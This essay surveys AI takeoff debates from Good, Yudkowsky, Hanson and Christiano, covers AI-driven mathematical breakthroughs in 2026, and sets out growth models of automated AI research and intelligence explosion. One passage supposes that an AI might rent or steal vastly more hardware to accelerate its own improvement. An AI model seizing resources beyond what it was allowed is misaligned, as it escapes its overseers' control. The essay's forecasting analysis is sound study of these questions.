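# Which AI-driven processes speed up first, and how their relative speeds shape takeoff scenarios

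## What takeoff means, and why processes can speed up at different times

In discussions of the future of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or effect. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts, and guesses have ranged from minutes to centuries. Forecasters care about it because it affects the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and limits how much time governments and companies would have to react.

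People usually explain why AI might improve so much by pointing to a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. AI can do some AI research (all the work of building better AI systems, including engineering and experiments), so better AI may lead to still better AI. Other loops involve chips, factories and the economy that pays for them. But for a long time people argued mostly about one loop or one number, and the vocabulary of takeoff comes from that argument.

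### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's keyhole

The British statistician I. J. Good put the idea forward at least twice. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which machines would take over the problems of science and technology and people would no longer have to work. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore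 be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good's argument doesn't include a rate, so it is equally consistent with an explosion lasting a week or a century. His definition is also stricter than the argument requires. A machine that was brilliant at designing machines but could do nothing else would start the same loop, while medicine and agriculture went on as before.

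Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to supply the missing dynamics in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), part of a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. If someone buys a bond and spends the interest, the total interest collected grows linearly (y = mt), but if they use the interest to buy more bonds, it grows exponentially (dy/dt = my). Human brains have stayed much the same while improving technology, and Yudkowsky thought an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be a stronger case of reinvestment. He thought the process would either peter out, because each improvement yielded too little further improvement, or run away ("go FOOM"). A pace that humans could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

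Besides self-improvement, Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees and humans, which have similar brains but very different abilities. He took this as weak evidence that general intelligence may resemble a machine that works far better once the last gear is added. An AI might also suddenly gain much more computing power. For example, a system running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its planned changes. If it then rented or stole ten thousand times as much hardware, and this made it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years, and every later improvement would run on the larger hardware base. Yudkowsky expected the real break to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

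One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had disclaimed any ability to predict the trajectory in numbers, and so could hardly rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing where an asteroid will go, and that most possible speeds are either too slow for humans to notice or too fast for them to follow. This reply is fair only if one already assumes an enormous range of possible speeds, which the post supports with analogies but no measurement. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this gap, and later recast Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as a question about growth rates, namely how much ability an AI gains for the ability it puts into improving itself.

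Hanson also disagreed with Yudkowsky's picture of a single system outgrowing the rest of the world. He expected many projects to advance roughly together. Barnett (2020) warns in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* against reading this as a belief in slow progress, since Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Hanson had imagined the first human-level AIs as uploaded human brains, a position that lost much of its relevance as machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the "gradualist torch" then passed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

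Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that the most powerful AI systems would arrive in a world already in upheaval. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. He also argued that this earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the later one would.

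To make the claim testable, Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. Christiano expected AI that could produce 50 per cent annual growth to come years before AI that could produce 100 per cent, but Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

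Economic growth has mostly followed the gradual pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, checked estimates of world output for any doubling in *n* years that did not follow an earlier doubling in 4*n* years. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. These exceptions are uncertain because estimates of output that far back are imprecise. But they fall around the spread of farming and the first cities, which suggests that large changes in how people live may not always come gradually.

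Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument against his view. If the last AI before the powerful one is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and the jump to the powerful one will be sudden. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or for skill at science. Engineers will select for usefulness from the start, so their early systems should look nothing like chimpanzees.

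Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a chat log in which Yudkowsky goes through the essay section by section and remains unpersuaded. His main complaint is that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology may not have even 10 per cent of the effect. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. Yudkowsky also argues that, whatever evolution's aims were, a modest change to a chimpanzee-like design produced something that copes with an enormous range of new problems, so designs with that property exist and AI developers may come across one.

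The human case shows that a small design change can produce a large jump in generality, but it doesn't show whether people deliberately looking for useful systems will find that change late and all at once. Christiano's explanation removes one reason to expect a jump, but it doesn't by itself establish that the gap between "very powerful" and "incredibly powerful" will last four years.

### What "slow" leaves open

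The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. On that scale, Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate. Readers who don't know this history will probably think "slow takeoff" means a process ten times longer than the one Christiano describes.

Raemon (2024) argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff may finish sooner by the calendar than one in which little happens until a late breakthrough, because people put AI to work on AI development early. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp" to "slow" and "fast". Yudkowsky had disputed Christiano's similar claim that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In Christiano's claim, "sooner" means relative to the arrival of superintelligence,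 and the date of that arrival is also in dispute. In Yudkowsky's drawing of the two takeoff curves, the slow one starts to rise a little earlier but reaches the top later.

Continuity, duration and suddenness are separate properties of a takeoff. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly matches an extrapolation of past progress. Duration is how long the whole takeoff lasts in clock time. Forethought, a research organisation, defines suddenness in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) as how long the handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes, which it thinks could be anything from months to decades. A sudden handover can bring only a modest speed-up, since AI might take over a field's research within a few months and make it only twice as fast. A takeoff can also be both continuous and fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares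 this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI goes from 20 to 100 per cent of human jobs, weighted by value, in about three years.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, breaks the old positions up in this way:

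| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress eventually feeds on itself and runs away | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| World economy afterwards | Ever faster growth, no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster growth, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
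| Ability spread over many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano are seen as opposites, but both expect runaway progress eventually. Hanson rejects this view but still expects growth faster than any in the history of industry.

### Ability and effect

The table's rows mix two kinds of quantity. A takeoff in capabilities is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do. A takeoff in effects is a rapid rise in what they bring about in the world, such as output, new physical technology and military power. Christiano's test measures effects. Yudkowsky was talking about capabilities, and expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI suddenly ended the world as we know it. In the 2021 log, vaccines illustrate the difference. People can already design one in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. Yudkowsky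 argued that a technical score may rise smoothly with investment, but that the relationship does not usually stay smooth through the whole chain from technology to thinking ability to impact.

Even with no bureaucracy, steady progress in AI can fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the AI part be 1 per cent of world output and quadruple every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. World output then grows by 6 per cent in the first year, 14 in the second, 42 in the third and 113 in the fourth. Over the four years before that fourth year it grew by less than 80 per cent, so it doubled in one year without first doubling in four. This counts as a fast takeoff, although the AI part never departed from a constant rate of growth. (Economists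 have further objections to output as a yardstick.)

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology instead. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year after AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. On the fast view, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly advances during those months, then makes centuries of progress in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI does not really start until machines also do the physical work behind AI, so physical technology begins to advance unusually fast earlier, and the transition takes years. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI soon but a very long wait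 before it transforms anything.

Cotra presents these as views about speed, but they are also views about order. On the fast view, software speeds up first and then speeds up everything else. On the slow view, software has to wait for factories. Participants in the older debate seldom framed it in terms of order. Yudkowsky mostly argued about how fast a single system's ability would grow, and Christiano about how fast world output would grow. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* does separate ability from economic growth, but its model assumes that if AI capabilities run away, economic growth does too. One exception in Barnett's catalogue is Eric Drexler, an engineer who expected separate AI services to become competent at separate tasks before any single system could do them all.

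### Returns, shoes and generation times

If processes can speed up separately, comparing them takes a description of how each loop behaves on its own. Let A be the level of some technology, hold the number of researchers fixed, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^(1−β).

The right-hand side contains A because existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. The number β measures diminishing returns, or how fast new ideas get harder to find as the field uses up the easy ones. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

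Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With β = 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the first ten take 1,023 years. With β = 0, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. With β = −1, each discovery makes the next one easier and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A goes to infinity at the end of the second year. This is explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. No real technology reaches infinity, so the equation stops applying before then. Growth accelerates more easily if the technology also does its own research, as AI might. In that case, the condition for acceleration is that r, the number of times the technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, exceeds 1.

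The same equation gives some idea of the size of Yudkowsky's keyhole. Take β = −0.1 and β = 0.1, on either side of the dividing line, and suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, then take about seven and a half years in the first case and fourteen in the second. The curves eventually diverge, since with β = −0.1, A becomes infinite just before year fifteen. But if the technology reaches physical limits after a thousandfold gain, growth would look roughly exponential up to that point for a fair range of returns. The exponent also doesn't determine whether the first doubling takes a year or a week. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* similarly objected that the growth rate m in its bond equation can take any value, and that no particular value separates fast from slow.

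Processes also depend on one another, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. Left and right shoes have σ = 0, because ten right shoes and a thousand left ones make only ten pairs. Most work allows some substitution. Suppose a job consists of two equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. Making one task ten times as productive raises total output about 1.8 times, and making it infinitely productive only doubles it. Whenever σ is below 1, a slow task is a weak link that limits total output, however productive the other tasks become. When σ is above 1, a fast enough process can keep raising total output more or less by itself.

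The last quantity is generation time, the time one trip around a feedback loop takes. Forethought estimated that training a new leading AI model takes about three months and building a new chip factory takes years. If each trip doubles the level of the technology, four trips give a sixteenfold gain, which takes one year at three months a trip and twelve years at three years a trip.

Generation time also matters for Yudkowsky's favourite comparison, the nuclear chain reaction. In the 2021 log, Yudkowsky points out that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different outcomes. After ten thousand generations, a thousand neutrons would die out at 0.999 and grow to about 22 million at 1.001. But at 1.001 each doubling takes 693 generations. Neutrons get through those quickly, while a loop that takes three months per cycle would need 173 years. Crossing the threshold determines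 whether a process grows without further help, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each generation takes.

A feedback loop with short cycles and poor returns might speed up first and then stall, while one with longer cycles and better returns might start later and overtake it. Either may have to wait for a bottleneck elsewhere. Forethought expects several gradual transitions at different times in different parts of AI progress, with software probably first. That forecast covers three loops within AI development. The wider question is which processes would speed up first, and what would follow, if those in mathematics, offices, factories and defences against threats also accelerated separately.

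## Mathematics: a field that sped up before most others

Mathematics is so far the clearest case of AI speeding up a whole field, and most of the change came between May and December 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a chatbot had settled a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years, about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. On 1 August the company published ten more results. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problems "yet". (These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics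 Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. People had solved one of them.)

Another fell about a month later.

### What AI systems proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Nobody knew whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they do. The proof describes a vortex, driven by a smooth outside force, that shrinks and stretches "like spaghetti" as it speeds up. A real fluid cannot reach unlimited speed, so the equations stop being a good description of one in this case.

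On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. One paper was about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate. It ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the much stronger claim that all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would limit the error to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10^16, the first limit is about 100 trillion and the second about 100 million.

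The stronger claim came six weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

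OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced three more discoveries. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and people had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Another discovery was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain puzzles are for computers, is false.

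The third concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*), and physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force. But nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's proof establishes this for the pure theory, which contains only the carriers of the force. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November.

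Then, in six papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains the difference between topology and smooth structure with the function y = x³. The function is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so the match is continuous in both directions but smooth in only one. An "exotic" sphere matches the ordinary sphere continuously, but no possible match is smooth in both directions. One such sphere is enough to refute the conjecture.

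AI also produced computer-checked versions of old proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem, which people proved in the 1990s, is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote its first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that Axiom Math's agents produced a checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

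### Why mathematics went early

Most of these results come with a proof in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from definitions and axioms by fixed rules. A small program checks the steps and rejects arguments that are plausible but wrong. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof within about a day. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

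An unreliable problem-solver is useful when its answers can be checked cheaply and with certainty, because wrong attempts cost little and do no damage. The model behind the October release tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to between $1,100 and $11,000 per result, which is still very little compared with the years of work mathematicians had put into some of these problems.

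Lean can't be the whole explanation, though. Only 42 per cent of the October results had a complete Lean certificate, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Checkable answers probably also helped earlier, during training, because developers can automatically reward a model when a program confirms its answer.

Mathematics also needs no physical experiments, so a model can test an idea as fast as it can write the idea down.

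The attempts can also run in parallel, and a company can add agents much faster than a university could add researchers. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and other groups to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

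Mathematics has all of these features, so we can't use it to determine how much each one contributed. Go has them too, since a program can score a game and play millions of others at the same time, and AI mastered Go years earlier. That fits the idea that easy verification predicts early acceleration. But companies also chose to use their best models on famous problems. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "inform the world about the pace of AI progress". A less prestigious field where results are equally easy to check might have had to wait longer.

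### What is slow now

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a version that experts had vetted, but it took weeks for Yang–Mills. OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, and *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes their experience. OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

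Understanding a proof takes longer still. The Riemann proof came with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Five days after the proof's release, it still lacked a complete human explanation, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an AI proof that starts where Yuen's 2016 paper stopped. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but expected to need some time to understand it, and found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

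Specialists now sometimes trust a computer-checked proof more than a written argument. OpenAI's papers on exotic spheres contain two arguments, only one of which has a Lean proof. The other uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted, but joked that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and invited readers to have their own AIs work on one.

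OpenAI's work has also led to disputes over credit. The company began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour, which turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a related problem. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning which method they were using. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and acknowledged that the pair had solved the related problem first. It also said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished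 ideas. If they decide they can't, the people with the best ideas will be the slowest to use the tools. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the Yang–Mills construction.

There may also be fewer mathematicians to do the digesting. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70 per cent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before the October release.

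Whether these steps are weak links depends on what counts as the output of mathematics. If the output is established theorems, the field has already sped up enormously, and the new theorems are supporting further work. For example, the October proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other results from the same release. If the output is human understanding, the gain is much smaller so far. OpenAI called its later manuscripts "raw research data".

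### Narrow and broad capabilities

Proving many more theorems does little for the economy. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the October result on the zeta function as "none", because the algorithms it improves were already fast enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI itself could speed up in this lopsided way.

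Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, and let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves. The model then splits ability in two. Narrow capabilities, C₁, help to improve algorithms, while broad capabilities, C₂, produce economic output. Write ε(X,Y) for the percentage change in X that follows from a 1 per cent change in Y. With human researchers and chips held fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if

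ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) > 1.

The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which equals 1 − β in the earlier notation. The second is the feedback loop through AI's own research. C₂ doesn't appear anywhere, so the loop can run away without the skills that most of the economy needs.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the sum has to exceed 1 after the addition of a third term:

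d log ε(C₂,A) / d log A.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a superelasticity. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises broad capabilities by some percentage, and the superelasticity measures how that percentage changes as algorithms improve. If it is zero, broad capabilities accelerate whenever algorithms do. If it is negative, each improvement in algorithms does less for the rest of the economy than the one before.

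If the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the third is −0.5, algorithms accelerate because 1.2 is more than 1, but broad capabilities don't because the total is only 0.7. Once algorithms are a hundred times as efficient, they improve 2.5 times as fast as before. But each 1 per cent improvement then has only a tenth of its original effect on broad capabilities, so these grow at a quarter of their old rate.

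The effect might shrink like this because broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues find evidence that the third term is close to zero for AI capabilities as a whole, which they measure with an index of benchmark results. But benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to mark, so the finding may not hold for the skills that matter most here.

They also admit that the clean division is a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly cover easily verified tasks, including coding and many parts of mathematics, and might later spread to other tasks. Late 2026 looks roughly like this. Millennium problems are being solved, but the best AI agent did acceptable work on only about 41 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test.

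### Will AI research follow mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, calls mathematics "a preview of what will happen to AI research". Patel argues from the strengths of current models, which try things with enormous persistence and connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new areas of mathematics, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians care about conjectures largely because working on them leads to new concepts, whereas an AI company mostly wants whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if there is no theory behind it.

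Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them already knew about attention, its central ingredient, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. This suggests that persistence and recombination can achieve a lot. But Patel picked this example with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many equally promising combinations of known ingredients would have failed, or what resources it would have taken to find out.

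Some AI research closely resembles proof checking. A program can measure how well a model predicts text it never saw in training, known as held-out loss, without any human judgement. Small experiments can also run in parallel, as proof checks can.

Engineers have difficulty choosing which number to use as a measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection from a reader, Cindy Wu, who wrote that defining measures that models can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered that for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, held-out loss is exactly what developers want to improve. For general ability, Patel suggested other tests, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argued that real improvements carry over to other tasks, since researchers built the transformer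 for translation and first debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.

The Yang–Mills committee ran into a mild form of Wu's problem when a valid proof turned out to prove slightly the wrong theorem. Five experts could fix that in a few weeks because they knew what the right theorem was. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a generally capable AI, and Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't do a video editor's job.

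Even a good measure gives weaker feedback than Lean. A checked proof stays correct, but a trick that improves a small model may do little for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If so, small experiments are a poor guide to some of the gains that matter most. The full test is to train a leading model, which takes a great many chips and about three months, roughly twenty times as long as it took to find and check the Navier–Stokes proof. A 9 per cent success rate is fine when a failure costs a few hundred dollars, but in AI research it is fine only if small experiments first rule out nearly all the bad ideas.

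Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. The record in mathematics supports that forecast better than it supports Patel's, and so do tests of open-ended AI research, in which AI agents have so far fallen short of human researchers.

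## AI research: can software progress speed itself up first?

AI agents may be worse than people at open-ended research today, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons to expect them to take over AI research before most other jobs. AI research is mostly digital, so an AI system can do it without a robot or a laboratory. It has many clear measures of success. A company that automated it would gain a big advantage over its competitors. And AI companies have better data on their own work than on anybody else's, as well as the expertise to judge it.

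AI research offers AI companies a greater commercial advantage than mathematics does. A theorem brings a company publicity, but a cheaper way to train models brings it better products and a head start on the next ones. An AI company also already has data on its own research, whereas it has to get data on most other office work from the firms that do it, such as law firms and accountants. The claim that AI research has clear measures of progress is weaker, because general ability is hard to measure.

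Software also has a short loop, since a company can put a better model to work on its research almost at once.

Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation would give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an error of about ten times in either direction. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models used on jobs of up to eight hours in one test of AI research tasks. It assumes that a model as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research.

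### When the loop speeds up

So many researchers would probably make progress faster at first. Whether it then keeps getting faster depends on how quickly the good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and β again measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ describes what extra researchers achieve. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

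Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) E^λ.

With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire people. But suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ−β).

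The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is larger than 1. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth slows even though the workforce keeps expanding.

E is plausibly proportional to A when software merely gets cheaper to run. But many improvements make models more capable instead, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in ability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the same proportion holds here too, which they call "potentially questionable". The assumption may be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

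Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress is slowing, and r is about 0.6.

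If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In this case r is about 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

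Software could improve dramatically even if its progress later fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software takes one month to double just after full automation, and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in the first year. They think this may be similar to today's yearly improvement from chips and software combined, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

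### Estimates of r

We can estimate r before AI takes over the research by looking at how human researchers have done. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software ends up growing r times as fast. So if software doubles twice each time the workforce doubles, r is 2.

Chan and colleagues take their figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. All three estimates are above the threshold, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and the first two include values low enough for a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they defined the field too narrowly, they missed people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it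 used.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for a wider set of examples. The central estimates include 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. After allowing for improvements these figures leave out, they guessed that r for AI software was between 1 and 4.

But all of this evidence comes from years when researchers had more and more chips, and some of the progress may be due to the chips. Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, which puts the threshold inside the range. They still considered a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely".

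Many of the citations are also between papers that share authors. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote Chan and colleagues' 22-author paper, and Parker Whitfill co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### How fast and how far

To turn r into a timetable, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each time software doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.

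They start from an estimate that software improvements now double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. After full automation, the first doubling would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6 and so on. For growth to become ten times as fast, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

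So after about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

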